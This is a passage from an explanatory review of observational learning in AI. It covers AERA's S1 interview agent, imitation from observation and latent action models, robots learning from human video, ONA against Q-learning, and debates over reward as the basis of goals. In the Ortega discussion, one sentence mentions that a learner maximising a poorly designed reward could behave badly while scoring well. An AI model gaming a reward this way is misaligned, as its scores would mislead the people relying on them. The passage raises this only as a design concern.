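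The researchers added a time limit to some sessions. S1 saw the interviewer interrupt the interviewee near the end, when time was running out. Later, when S1 was the interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately took longer than usual over the first questions, which S1 had never seen anyone do. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun, and interrupted.

S1 learned to interrupt from sessions in which the human interviewer did so, according to OpenAERA's *Media*. An agent that had only learned to interrupt towards the end of an interview would have let the guest continue, but S1 interrupted because it predicted that it would fail to reach its goal. This is the clearest case in the experiments of an agent using an observed action to serve a goal in a new situation.

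It is less certain that S1 could have interviewed a stranger. According to OpenAERA, the people S1 watched were named Kris and Eric, which match the first names of AERA's two designers, Kris Thórisson and Eric Nivel. S1's partner in the tests was one of the same two people. Nivel and colleagues expect S1's skills to work with a wider range of people, because the developers were not trained actors and did not follow a script. But the developers knew what S1 could handle and tried not to make mistakes. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that S1 would have needed well over 20 hours if it had heard incorrect language.

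### What S1 was told in advance

The researchers gave S1 a "seed" of starting knowledge. It covered part of nearly every aspect of the task:

| Aspect | What the researchers supplied | What S1 learned |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The interviewee should get thanks or another question; the interviewer should get the interviewee to speak | Which behaviour achieves this |
| Movement | Commands to move the hand, grab, release and point, with models of the effects of commands | When to use them, and with which words |
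| Language | A speech recogniser whose output they restricted to 100 words | Word order, and which answers fit which questions |
| Scene | Categories such as object type, colour and each person's role | Which object "it" or "this" refers to |

An observer can start with a goal and still learn by watching, like the thirsty observer at the gate. But the researchers gave S1 the goals of the people it was watching, so it didn't have to work out what an interviewer or an interviewee is trying to do. They also made learning easier by defining "pleasing the interviewer" as hearing "thank you" or a new question, which identified the moments in hours of data that S1 most needed to explain.

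In La Tona's version of the task, hearing "thank you" counts as success at the system's own goal. If S1 worked the same way, it could treat thanks given to the person it was watching as its own success. This would resemble vicarious reinforcement, though S1 would still have received no reward for its own actions.

Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues argue in *Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture* (2013) that no system can learn efficiently in the real world without some initial knowledge, so a programmer has to write a minimal amount for each new domain. OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls this "a tiny amount of bootstrap code". For an earlier prototype, the code filled about 20 pages of the technical report, 12 of them on speech.

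The reply is convincing for the commands and categories, because children and chimpanzees also start with a body and with senses that sort what they perceive. It is weaker for the goals, because a large part of learning from a demonstrator is working out what the demonstrator wants. S1 learned how to conduct an interview by watching, but it did not learn the purpose of an interview that way. An experiment that withheld the goals could show whether AERA can discover them.

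The interview also suited AERA's method because S1 could perceive most of what it needed. An interviewee's answer depended on the question and the object, and S1 had data about both. A demonstrator with private knowledge, like the one at the two levers, would have been harder to learn from. Nivel and colleagues acknowledge that S1 had difficulty with hidden causes. S1 also could not form a hypothesis and set up its own experiment to test it.

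### Finding subgoals in Sokoban

An earlier study from the same project, *Learning Problem Solving Skills from Demonstration* (Dindo, Chella and colleagues, 2011), focused on how to break a demonstration into parts. It used a simplified version of Sokoban in which three blocks each had to reach a given position on a grid. The program had its own architecture, but Nivel and colleagues later built most of the results of such studies into AERA.

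The program began by acting at random to learn what its moves did. After 50 games of 50 moves each, it correctly predicted 37.5% of outcomes in a set of test situations. After 300 games of at least 100 moves each, it predicted all of them. Playing more games helped much more than playing longer ones, because random moves seldom took the program far from where it started.

It then watched a person solve puzzles and interpreted each demonstration in three steps:

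1. For each move, it looked for the model of its own that best explained what had happened. To do this, it asked what action the model would have chosen, predicted the result and compared this with the result it saw.
2. It searched the resulting sequence of models for key states, which became subgoals.
3. For each subgoal, it built a larger model: in a situation like this one, with this final goal, aim for this subgoal first.

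The program could therefore reach a subgoal with different moves from the demonstrator's, which makes this a form of emulation. It could also simulate its own next decisions. In one of La Tona's examples, the agent aims to push a block down but first moves another block out of the way, although moving that block is not one of its current goals.

Nine doctoral students from the laboratory gave the demonstrations, playing 12 games each on average, and then rated the program's performance out of ten. More than 80% rated it above 6. When the program dealt with an obstacle in advance, the ratings were at least 8.

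This is weak evidence that the program's performance came from the demonstrations. The judges were colleagues of the researchers and had taught the program themselves. Dindo and colleagues don't report what proportion of the puzzles it solved or compare it with the same program before the demonstrations. They also gave the program a formula that scored each position by how far the blocks were from their targets and how freely the blocks and the agent could move. A program that had this formula and could accurately predict the results of its moves might solve some of the puzzles without a teacher.

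### Later work on AERA

It is unclear whether anyone outside the project has repeated the interviews or the Sokoban study. Members of the project extended the Sokoban work in two 2013 papers, one on simulating future events. AERA was still under development in 2026, according to OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA*, with funding from Cisco Systems since 2019. But the demonstrations on the project's website are still S1's interviews, and the example of the hand and the sphere involved no demonstrator.

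The public code, maintained by the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM), includes a checklist of what the current version has demonstrated. Learning from a failed prediction is ticked, as is learning from changes, which did not trigger learning in S1. Learning from the unexpected achievement of a goal, one of S1's two triggers for learning, is not ticked for the ordinary case in which a desired event occurs. Anyone repeating the interviews with this code would probably have to get that part working first.

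## How do neural networks learn from watching, with no actions or rewards given?

A video of the demonstrator at the gate shows a hand going down, a lever moving and the gate opening, but not the commands that moved the hand. A neural network can still learn to open the gate. It can infer the missing commands from its own experience, practise until its behaviour resembles the video, or identify the different kinds of action in the video and later match them to its own commands. For each method, the network needs either some experience of controlling its own body or a substitute that researchers supply.

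### Why ordinary copying needs the actions

The simplest way to train a network to imitate is behavioural cloning. The training data are pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it, and training makes the network more likely to choose that action in that situation. *Behavioral Cloning from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) mentions a drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from pictures labelled with the right flying commands.

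An ordinary video has no action labels, so the network has no recorded actions to learn to reproduce. A NARS program at the gate avoids this problem because it receives the demonstrator's press as a named event.

### Labelling the video from the observer's own experience

Torabi and colleagues fill in the missing labels in four steps:

1. The observer acts at random and records each situation, its command and the situation that followed.
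2. It trains an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at two successive situations and estimates which command led from one to the other.
3. It applies this model to each pair of successive situations in the demonstration and labels the pair with the most probable command.
4. It trains a policy on the labelled demonstration by behavioural cloning.

If the observer's arm dropped whenever the observer issued the command "lower arm", it will give that label to the demonstrator's dropping hand. The model uses only information about the body, such as the positions of an arm's joints, so the observer can reuse it for other tasks with the same body.

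The observer never receives a reward, but it may need a lot of experience. In simulations, it took 1,000 random steps to prepare for balancing a pole on a cart and 500,000 to prepare for making an ant-like robot run. It then balanced the pole as well as the expert, and ran the ant almost as well as a leading method that had access to the demonstrator's actions. It was worse at getting a car up a mountain than the methods with that access.

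Random movements may never reach the situations that matter. For example, a robot that always falls over immediately learns little about which commands would keep it walking. In a variant of the method, the observer tries out its new policy, adds the results to its experience and repeats the last three steps. This improved performance but required more practice after the demonstration.

### Practising until the behaviour matches

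The same researchers also developed a method without an inverse model. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018), the observer practises while a second network, the discriminator, compares its behaviour with the demonstrator's. The discriminator looks at two successive situations and estimates the probability D that they came from the observer. The observer then receives

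reward = −log D

The observer gets a reward of 0.11 if the discriminator is 90% sure that a transition came from the observer, and 2.30 if it is only 10% sure. The discriminator keeps training on the observer's latest attempts, so the observer has to keep improving until the two sets of transitions look alike.

This is reinforcement learning with a reward-like signal computed from how closely the observer matches the demonstrator. The method uses no reward for the task itself, so a thirsty observer trained this way would get high rewards for walking to the food as the demonstrator did.

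The practice helps in tasks where small errors add up. Behavioural cloning from observation did badly in simulated hopping and walking, perhaps because the observer has to learn to stand before it can learn to move forward. The adversarial method did much better, since the observer experienced its own errors and could correct them. With only images to learn from, it fell short of the expert but matched a reinforcement learner that used the same images and the true task reward. The images may therefore have limited its performance.

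The observer has to practise again for every new task, and it may be unable to make some of the demonstrator's movements. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) lists the assumption that the observer can make them all among the main limitations of earlier work. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) proposes that a robot use its own experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it can reproduce, and weight them accordingly when training the discriminator. Price and Boutilier's observer needed a similar test when it couldn't move in the same directions as its demonstrator.

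### Finding the actions in the video

Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, reversed the order by having the observer learn from the demonstration before acting. They assumed that a small number of unknown causes, called latent actions, can explain every change from one situation to the next.

Suppose the demonstrator moves along a line, going one step right 80% of the time and one step left 20% of the time. A network that makes a single prediction learns to predict the average, 0.6 of a step to the right, which is a move the demonstrator never makes. The network of Edwards and colleagues makes one prediction for each latent action, and training corrects only the prediction closest to what happened. With two latent actions, one prediction approaches a full step right and the other a full step left. The network also learns how likely each latent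 action is in each situation. Here it learns 0.8 and 0.2, because these weights give the correct average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

The network now has a policy, but it is expressed in terms of "latent action 1" and "latent action 2". To connect these to real commands, the observer acts and checks which latent action would have predicted the result. Edwards and colleagues compare this to watching a friend play a video game and then working out what the joystick does.

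After training on 50,000 observed situations, the observer matched the expert at balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm within 100 steps of acting for itself. It did less well in CoinRun, a platform game that it had to learn from images. It clearly beat behavioural cloning from observation in that game but did not match the expert, and in some runs it learned nothing.

Recent latent-action models mostly follow a design from *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023). One network compares two successive video frames and summarises the difference in a short code. Another network reconstructs the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The code must be short, or the first network could pass on the whole later frame. As *Segment to Focus* (2026) explains, the program then labels all the videos with these codes and trains a policy to predict the code from the current frame. It uses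 a small set of recordings with known actions to translate the codes into commands.

### When the latent action is something else

The code records whatever helps to reconstruct the next frame, which may not be the demonstrator's action. If a crowd is moving behind the gate, the code may describe the crowd.

*What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (2025) analyses a simplified, linear latent action model. The model's code captures the changes that vary most, whether the agent or somebody else causes them. The model captured the agent's effects first when the other changes were half as strong, but it captured the other changes first when they were twice as strong, and then no code length kept them out. Random noise that was independent across parts of the image did little harm.

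Distractions that move along with the agent's actions are also a problem. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), the standard method performed poorly on simulated robots when these distractions were present. Design changes made the codes eight times better on a measure of how well they reveal the true actions. Giving the model the true actions for 2.5% of the data while it learned the codes improved the resulting behaviour 4.2 times on average. Earlier models used known actions only to translate the finished codes, which might already describe the wrong thing.

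*Segment to Focus* uses image segmentation to separate the agent from the rest of the picture, in an attempt to avoid needing known actions. This helps when there is a crowd in the background, but somebody has to decide what counts as the agent. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that a modified training objective recovers suitable representations of the actions under certain conditions, though ordinary video may not meet those conditions.

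In this error, the learner has not identified which action the demonstrator took, whereas in causal confusion it knows the action but misjudges what prompted it.

### Explaining the video with a model of one's own body

Zhang, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues (2023), in *Action Inference by Maximising Evidence*, developed a method called AIME, in which the observer first learns how its own body works. It uses recordings of its past actions and their results to train a world model, a network that predicts what it will observe if it takes certain actions. The observer then stops changing this model and watches a demonstration without actions. It looks for a policy whose actions would make the demonstration as probable as possible:

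best policy = the policy that maximises log p(observations in the demonstration | actions chosen by the policy)

In practice, it maximises a lower bound on this quantity, because the bound is easier to calculate. Suppose its model predicts that the lever will go down with probability 0.9 after a push and 0.05 after a pull. If the lever goes down in a demonstration, a push is 18 times as good an explanation as a pull.

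An inverse dynamics model is meant to infer the demonstrator's actual command, which may be impossible from observation alone. For example, someone pushing against a wall looks the same whether they push gently or hard. AIME only has to infer an action that would produce the same visible result, so this difference doesn't matter.

Zhang and colleagues tested AIME with a simulated two-legged walker and a simulated cheetah. In one test, the walker had to learn to run, using experience of its body from other tasks. AIME improved with as few as two demonstrations, while behavioural cloning from observation typically needed 10 to 20 to do better than random. With few demonstrations, AIME even beat behavioural cloning that used the true actions. Its advantage was smaller with the cheetah, partly because the cheetah's commands hardly matter while it is in the air mid-flip.

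AIME uses no rewards while imitating, but much of the experience used to train its world model came from agents that were learning other tasks by reinforcement, so rewards had influenced which movements the model learned. AIME also did well with the walker when the experience came from an agent that had explored without a task. In all the tests, the demonstrator had the same body and sensors as the observer, so they did not show whether a robot could use the method to learn from watching a person.

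### Robots that learn from human video

Most recent robot systems estimate the demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator wears a camera on their head, and software estimates the positions of their hands. The network uses these estimated movements in place of recorded commands, so it can learn by something close to ordinary behavioural cloning.

*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict wrist and finger movements from a very large collection of such videos, then adapted it to a robot with human-like hands. *HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used much less video. Its software replaces the person's arm in the picture with a drawing of a robot gripper, and treats the thumb and index finger as the gripper's two fingers.

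In *HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a robot watches one video of a person doing a new task and then attempts it without further training. The network estimates how far through the task the robot is, predicts what the robot's own cameras should see next, and derives a movement from that prediction.

| Work | Human video | Robot data | Result on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 20,854 hours, plus 50 hours matched to the robot's set-up | 4 hours, then 20 to 100 demonstrations per task | Average success on five tasks 54% higher than without this training |
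| Wang and colleagues | 30 minutes per task | None | 92.5% success on four tasks, 40 trials each |
| Chen and colleagues | 5,847 videos, then one per new task | 193,462 recorded attempts at 229 tasks | 62% average success on new tasks, 20 trials each |

The tasks differ too much to rank the systems by these percentages. Wang and colleagues didn't need robot data because they manually specified which parts of a human hand correspond to the gripper, and because existing software moves the arm to a given position. They also trained a separate policy for each task. A network trained on 30 minutes of remote-controlled robot demonstrations succeeded only 51.2% of the time, but it used a different learning method, so the human video may not explain the whole difference.

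The robot in Chen and colleagues' study could learn from one video because it had already learned to follow a demonstrated procedure from many robot recordings. A version trained only on the pairs of human videos and robot recordings performed poorly. The best competing system reached 56% after training on 50 robot demonstrations of each new task. Systems given only a written instruction scored at least 45 percentage points below the study's robot. All the tests used one two-armed robot, and a video doesn't show how hard the person is pressing.

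Human video can be more useful than robot data at the general stage of training. *HumanScale* (2026) trained the same kind of model on equal amounts of each and found that the one trained on human video generalised better. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) compared success in simulated tasks, using 5,000 hours of each kind of data. In unfamiliar scenes, the model trained on human video succeeded in 52.3% of trials, against 45.6% for the one trained on robot data. Both models then trained on the same robot demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that robots can learn the tasks without such demonstrations.

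Training on more human video has improved results up to the largest amounts tried so far. Zheng and colleagues' robot had an average task-completion score of 0.30 after training on 1,000 hours and 0.71 after 20,000. In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), success on four tasks rose with every increase up to 7,831 hours, with the amount of robot data held constant. It is less clear how far these gains carry over to other robot bodies. Zheng and colleagues also found large gains with a three-fingered hand, but *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes it as an open question whether the method works as well for hands very unlike a human's.

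Robot data remains important in most of this work. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), from the company Physical Intelligence, found that human videos helped most when the network had already trained on a wide variety of tasks, scenes and robots. According to *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which reviews such results, success then rose from 32% to 71% in one setting that only the human videos covered. It also describes a project in which too much human data relative to robot data worsened performance.

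Robots can now do some everyday tasks without being trained on them specifically. The humanoid robot in *VioLA* (2026), which learned from human data, succeeded in 31 of 35 trials across seven tasks, including closing a laptop and taking a coat and folding it over its other arm, but failed all five trials of an eighth task. It also knocked over a shampoo bottle while reaching for it and once dropped the coat halfway through, so learning roughly where to move its hand was not enough. For entirely new tasks, *Zero-WAM* (2026) argues that the right data are still missing, because everyday videos show varied behaviour but have no matching robot recordings.

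### Planning with a model learned from video

A network can use video to learn how scenes change, rather than what the demonstrator does, and then plan its own actions. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video with no record of the actions taken. They hid parts of each video and trained the network to predict a summary of the missing parts. Because it didn't have to reproduce every pixel, it could ignore unpredictable details such as the exact position of each blade of grass.

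The researchers then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how a robot arm's movements change the summary of the scene. These recordings included failures and had no labels for task or success. To use the model, a person gives the robot a picture of the goal. The program searches for the movements whose predicted result is closest to that picture, carries out the first one, and repeats the search from the new scene.

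This worked without rewards or further training on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the recordings. The arms could move to within 4 cm of a target position and could pick up objects and place them elsewhere, though researchers tested each task only ten times. For picking and placing, they had to supply two pictures of intermediate stages as well as one of the final stage.

### Compared with reasoning systems

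Reasoning systems need fewer examples than neural networks mainly when someone else has already described the scene. OpenNARS formed its rule about selling cars after one example, which it received in symbols, and AERA's S1 began its 20 hours of watching with words and types of object already defined. Edwards and colleagues' network, by contrast, needed 50,000 observed situations to learn to balance a pole. But networks can also learn from very few demonstrations after enough preparation, as AIME did with two and the robot in Chen and colleagues' study did with one.

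A person can read a NARS rule, but researchers have to use a network's predictions and behaviour to infer what it has learned. In CoinRun, for example, they could see that the pictures predicted for some latent actions showed the character jumping. *MoCaP* (Cai, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) combines networks with program code that a person can inspect. It turns human videos into guidance for a robot controlled by that code. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials on each of two tasks that involved moving around and handling objects. The code shows how the robot organises a task, but not how the networks recognised what was in the video.

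The approaches differ most when the observer has a new goal. A policy learned by behavioural cloning or adversarial imitation would still take the thirsty observer to the food. An inverse dynamics model or AIME's world model is reusable, but the observer would need a demonstration of someone going to the water. The planner of Assran and colleagues comes closest to a set of rules, because the observer could give it a picture of the water within reach as its goal.

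Even so, it might not find the lever, because pressing the lever doesn't immediately make the scene look more like the goal, and the planner looks only a short way ahead. Somebody might have to supply a picture of the open gate as an intermediate goal, as the researchers did for picking and placing. A NARS program with the rule about the lever can derive that subgoal itself.

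## When is learning by observation better than learning from reward, and when is it worse?

Learning by observation is better than learning from reward when trial and error is dangerous or nobody can specify a suitable reward, provided the learner has a skilled agent to watch. Learning from reward is better when there is no demonstrator, or when the learner must outperform any demonstrator it could find. Few experiments compare the two directly. Even in the best-documented comparison of a NARS program with a reinforcement learner, both systems learned from their own actions.

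### How Q-learning updates a value

Q-learning is a standard model-free method. It keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and after every action it changes the entry for what it just did:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the learner received, s′ is its new situation, and the maximum is the value of the best action a′ there. The discount γ reduces the value of later rewards. The bracketed term is the difference between what the action turned out to be worth and the value in the table, and α is the fraction of that difference added to the entry.

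Suppose a learner starts at the closed gate with every value at 0, α at 0.5 and γ at 0.9, and food gives a reward of 1. On the first visit, pressing the lever gives no reward, so its value stays at 0. Walking to the food then gives a reward of 1, so the value of walking rises to 0.5. On the second visit, the best action at the open gate has a value of 0.5, so the value of pressing the lever rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. With each visit, the reward begins to affect the value of an action one step further from the food.

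Eligibility traces speed this up. Each action leaves a trace that is multiplied by γλ at every step, and each later surprise changes the values of all recent actions in proportion to their traces. With λ at 0.8, the trace of the press has faded to 0.72 when the learner reaches the food, so pressing gets a value of 0.36 on the first visit. Hammer notes that ONA's discount for the time between two events serves the same purpose.

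An observer outside the enclosure has no r of its own to put into the formula until it acts.

### ONA against a Q-learner

Hammer gave ONA and a Q-learner with eligibility traces the same inputs in three simple games, one of them in two versions. When the desired event occurred, ONA registered that it had reached its goal and the Q-learner received a reward of 1. Each program had ten runs of 10,000 steps in each version. The average results at the end were:

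| Game | What the score measures | ONA | Q-learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong with a stop action | Share of balls that hit the bat | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong without a stop action | Share of balls that hit the bat | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Grid with walls | Food items collected | 91 | 87 |

Only the first version of Pong shows a large difference. The programs' input was whether the ball was to the left of the bat, to the right or in line with it. The action "left" set the bat moving, and it kept moving until another action changed its motion. What happened next therefore depended partly on an earlier action, which the input didn't include.

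Q-learning assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present situation and action. This was false with a moving bat, because the result of doing nothing while the ball was on the left depended on whether the bat was already moving, and the Q-learner's table had only one entry for both cases. The Q-learner never learned to use the stop action, whereas ONA learned it in seven of its ten runs. In those seven runs, ONA had one reliable rule for getting the bat in line with the ball and another for stopping there.

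The gap almost disappeared when Hammer removed the stop action, which supports this explanation, though removing it also made the game easier. A Q-learner that could perceive the bat's direction, or a reinforcement learner with a memory, might also have closed the gap, but the comparison included neither. The grid result is less clear than it looks in the table, because Hammer describes the Q-learner as slightly ahead at the end of the learning curves.

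None of these tests involved watching another agent, so they don't provide evidence that learning by observation beats learning from reward. The baseline was also simple. Hammer reports one setting of the Q-learner for each game, always with γ at 0.1, so a reward three steps away counted for a thousandth of an immediate one. An earlier study compared ONA with two deep reinforcement learners, which use neural networks instead of a table, but Hammer considers it weaker evidence because the programs received different inputs. Beikmohammadi and Magnússon (2023), in *Comparing NARS and Reinforcement Learning*, later tested ONA and Q-learning in a wider set of environments and found ONA competitive, particularly where actions had random results, but their tests didn't include a demonstrator either.

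The scores suggest that a program can store rules instead of values with little loss in performance on simple tasks. It then gains the advantages of rules, including the ability to learn them by watching.

### What watching can save

A reinforcement learner finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. In a simulation it can then start another episode, but an animal may die, as Hammer points out. An observer can avoid this risk by watching another agent take the action.

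In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Borsa, Heess and colleagues, 2019), a learner and another agent, the teacher, shared a grid containing two fruits that looked the same to both. One fruit gave a reward of 1 and the other a penalty of 0.1. When the teacher ate a fruit, it briefly changed colour to show whether the fruit was good. A learner with memory learned to wait for the teacher to try one and then go straight to the good fruit.

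On its own, such a learner would guess right half the time and otherwise incur the penalty before taking the good fruit, so waiting gained it only 0.05 points on average. Waiting would help far more if the bad fruit were poisonous. But it works only if a teacher risks taking the bad fruit, because if every agent waited, none would learn which fruit was good.

Learning by observation can also remove the need to design a reward. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, gives the examples of a child learning how to apologise and a driver learning how people merge in traffic. It would be hard to design a reward for each action that captured what counts as rude, and a learner that maximised a poor reward could behave badly while scoring well. The learner can instead get much of this information by watching how other people behave.

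Third, an observer that has stored reusable rules has less to learn when the goal changes. Hammer expects this to matter more for household robots than for game-playing programs, because a robot's users want different things from one day to the next. But a model-based reinforcement learner has much the same advantage.

### What reward adds

A learner that only imitates can't reliably become better than the agents it copies, whereas one that receives rewards can keep whatever works, including moves no demonstrator would make. In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) trained a program entirely on games against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against an earlier program that had begun by learning from human games and had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Go suits this approach because the rules determine who has won and a program can safely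 play millions of games.

Some observers can also outperform their demonstrators, for instance by planning a better route to a goal they have inferred, but they still have to act to find out whether the improvement works.

Learning from reward also works when there is nobody to watch, and a learner that has relied on a demonstrator may do badly when the demonstrator leaves. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, simulated this with reinforcement learners in a walled 10 × 10 grid. Four sites were worth 0, 25, 50 or 75 points on average, and a move that earned nothing carried a one-point penalty. An expert searched the same grid during the first ten episodes and was absent for the next ten.

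Some learners mixed a tendency to move towards the expert into their own choices. Others added a fixed bonus to the stored value of each action they saw the expert take. None of them tried to infer what the expert wanted. Both kinds had a model-free version and a model-based version, which also learned where each move led and practised on imagined moves. All four did better than solitary learners while the expert was present. After it left, their results diverged:

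| How the learner had used the expert | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Moved towards it | Fell below a model-free learner that had always been alone | Kept improving and overtook the learners that had used bonuses |
| Gave its actions a bonus | Kept up its performance | Kept up its performance |

The model-free follower had probably learned reliable values only along the expert's routes. The model-based follower had taken the same routes, but it could replan using what it had learned about the grid.

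In a second experiment, Keßler and colleagues swapped the values of two sites when the expert left. The bonuses could now steer learners towards the wrong site, and the learners' scores fell at first, but all the model-based learners recovered. In a third experiment, the learners started from new positions, and the model-based ones that had watched an expert still outperformed the one that hadn't.

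All these learners received their own rewards throughout, so the simulations measure how much watching adds to learning from reward. None of the observers inferred the expert's goal, and the walls never moved. Within those limits, the results suggest that whether a learner copies matters less than whether it builds a usable model while copying.

### Reinforcement learners that learn to watch

The learner that waited for the teacher to try a fruit was an ordinary reinforcement learner. It could see the teacher, among other things, but its program had no component for understanding other agents and gave it no reward for following or imitating them.

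In the main experiment of Borsa and colleagues, the goal was in one of the eight corners of two rooms, and only the teacher could see which. A learner on its own could do no better than visit the corners in an efficient order, but a learner that could see the teacher learned to follow it to the goal. Seeing the teacher gives the learner more information to base its choices on. Because the learner can always ignore that information, its best possible policy is at least as good as it would be alone, as long as the teacher doesn't get in its way.

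The learner could then follow the teacher through a layout of nine rooms it had never seen, but it had learned little about the rooms. When the researchers removed the teacher, the learner waited for it in the starting room unless a goal was in view. They fixed this by gradually hiding the teacher more during training, from a quarter of the time to always, until the learner could manage alone.

Another version of the task had two identical fruits, and the one that rewarded the teacher penalised the learner. Only the teacher knew which was which. A learner with memory learned to see which fruit the teacher was heading for and take the other, instead of following. Learners with four extra diagonal moves used them more than half the time instead of copying the teacher's steps.

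Over many episodes, the learner found through reward that the teacher's behaviour was worth attending to. Within a single episode, it learned where the goal was by watching the teacher, before it received any reward there. A bumblebee that copies other bees' choice of flower may have acquired the habit in a similar way.

Reward doesn't always produce this habit. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) tested whether reinforcement learners could learn a general skill of imitation and apply it to a new object. A computer-controlled peer showed how to get an apple, for example by pushing a generator or toggling a box open, and then put everything back. The learner had to use the object in the same way, and a wrong action put the apple out of reach for the rest of the episode. After training on five kinds of problem, the learners were tested on a door, which was new to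 them.

The researchers trained learners with three strengths of an exploration bonus, an extra reward for seeing new things, but none of them could use the peer's demonstration with the door. With the weakest bonus, the learner solved the training problems perfectly, but it ignored the peer and discovered for itself how each object worked. With the strongest bonus, it paid so much attention to the peer that it failed even the training problems.

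A learner trained with reward seems to learn to watch another agent when it can't get the same information more easily on its own. In Borsa and colleagues' rooms, the goal moved every episode, so no amount of experience could replace watching. But the five training objects always worked the same way, so a learner could memorise them.

Kovač and colleagues describe two earlier projects that had more success with imitation. In 2021, Ndousse and colleagues trained reinforcement learners to also predict what would happen next, and these agents learned to imitate experts in mazes that were hard to explore alone. In 2022, Bhoopchand and colleagues trained agents that could imitate an expert within a single episode in complex three-dimensional worlds. To handle new objects, Kovač and colleagues suggested using large networks already trained on many other tasks.

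Later robots fit that suggestion. For example, one that Chen and colleagues built can do many new tasks after watching a single human video of each. But they tested it differently from the door test and trained it mostly on recorded behaviour, so its success doesn't show that reward alone would have produced the ability.

### Is every goal a reward?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. If it is true, an observer that wants water is maximising some reward, even if nobody has written that reward down. The hypothesis is about what goals are, so an agent could still learn how to reach them by watching others.

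Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward based only on the current situation and action. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and has to press a different lever in each. Left then right and right then left should both earn the most total reward. This is possible only if the two levers in each room earn the same reward, but then pressing left twice earns just as much. The problem disappears if the agent's situation in the second room includes what it did in the first, so a defender of the hypothesis can blame the description of the situation.

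Having several goals causes a more practical difficulty. Designers usually give each goal a weight and combine them into one number, but Hammer cites an argument that this fails when nobody knows the weights in advance. NARS keeps its goals separate, so it must decide between them when they conflict.

Ortega objects to defining purpose in terms of reward, and calls this a historical modelling choice. Ortega notes that the designer has to set the discount, which determines how much the distant future matters, and that the agent can't discover it from experience. In this view, a reward is one more thing an agent may observe, alongside demonstrations and instructions.

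Silver and Sutton (2025) argue almost the opposite in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They think agents should learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on measurements of the world. For a user who wants to get fitter, these measurements might include heart rate and hours of sleep. They argue that programs trained on human data are approaching a limit in fields such as mathematics and science, because the data can't contain discoveries nobody has made.

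This is a strong argument about where new knowledge comes from, at least where results are easy to measure, but a weaker one about purpose. A computer can check whether a proof is right, but no instrument measures whether an apology was sincere. An agent could also learn from its own experiments without a reward, as NARS does when it weakens a rule after a failed prediction.

### Imitation as a foundation for general agents

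Ortega's alternative is a mathematical ideal, an agent that could learn any behaviour a computer program can describe by imitating the world around it. It works like this:

1. The agent considers every program that could generate a complete history of actions and observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. This extends Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction from the 1960s.
2. After each observation, it gives more weight to the programs that predicted it better. It doesn't count its own actions as evidence, which protects it from self-delusion.
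3. When it has to act, it draws its next action at random from the programs' weighted predictions of what comes next.

The standard for the agent's actions is what the world would have done in its place. Ortega compares this to learning to cook with a chef, who sometimes demonstrates the next step and sometimes waits for the learner to take it. When the chef waits, the learner aims to take the step the chef would have taken.

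The theorem limits how far the agent can stray from that target over its whole life:

expected total divergence ≤ r × C, where C = −log(initial weight of the true program)

Divergence measures how far the agent's probabilities for the next action are from the target's. If the chef would certainly add salt and the learner gives this a probability of one half, the divergence is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. r is an upper limit on the odds that the agent takes a given turn, so it is 1 if a fair coin decides each turn.

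Suppose the program that describes the world is 1,000 bits long, which gives it a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Then C is about 693. If there is always exactly one right action, the expected number of mistakes is at most about 693, however long the agent runs. If the agent has to act nine times out of ten, r is 9 and the limit rises to about 6,240. If the target is random, the theorem still implies that the agent's probabilities will be far from the target only a finite number of times.

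The proof relies on the demonstrations. The true program is among those the agent considers, so the agent's predictions of what it sees, including the demonstrated actions, can be worse than the true program's only by a fixed total amount. Chance decides which actions the agent sees and which it must supply, so its errors on its own turns can't be much worse than its errors in predicting demonstrations.

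This guarantee needs strong assumptions. The coin that decides who acts on each turn must not depend on what the demonstrator would have done, beyond what the agent already knows. The guarantee fails if the chef demonstrates the easy steps and leaves the hard ones to the agent. It also fails if the agent can tell in advance which turns will be its own, because it might then learn one habit for watching and another for acting.

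The theorem also assumes that, given the same visible history, an action has the same consequences whoever takes it. This assumption fails when a hidden fact guides only the demonstrator, as with the two-lever gate, so the theorem doesn't guarantee success there.

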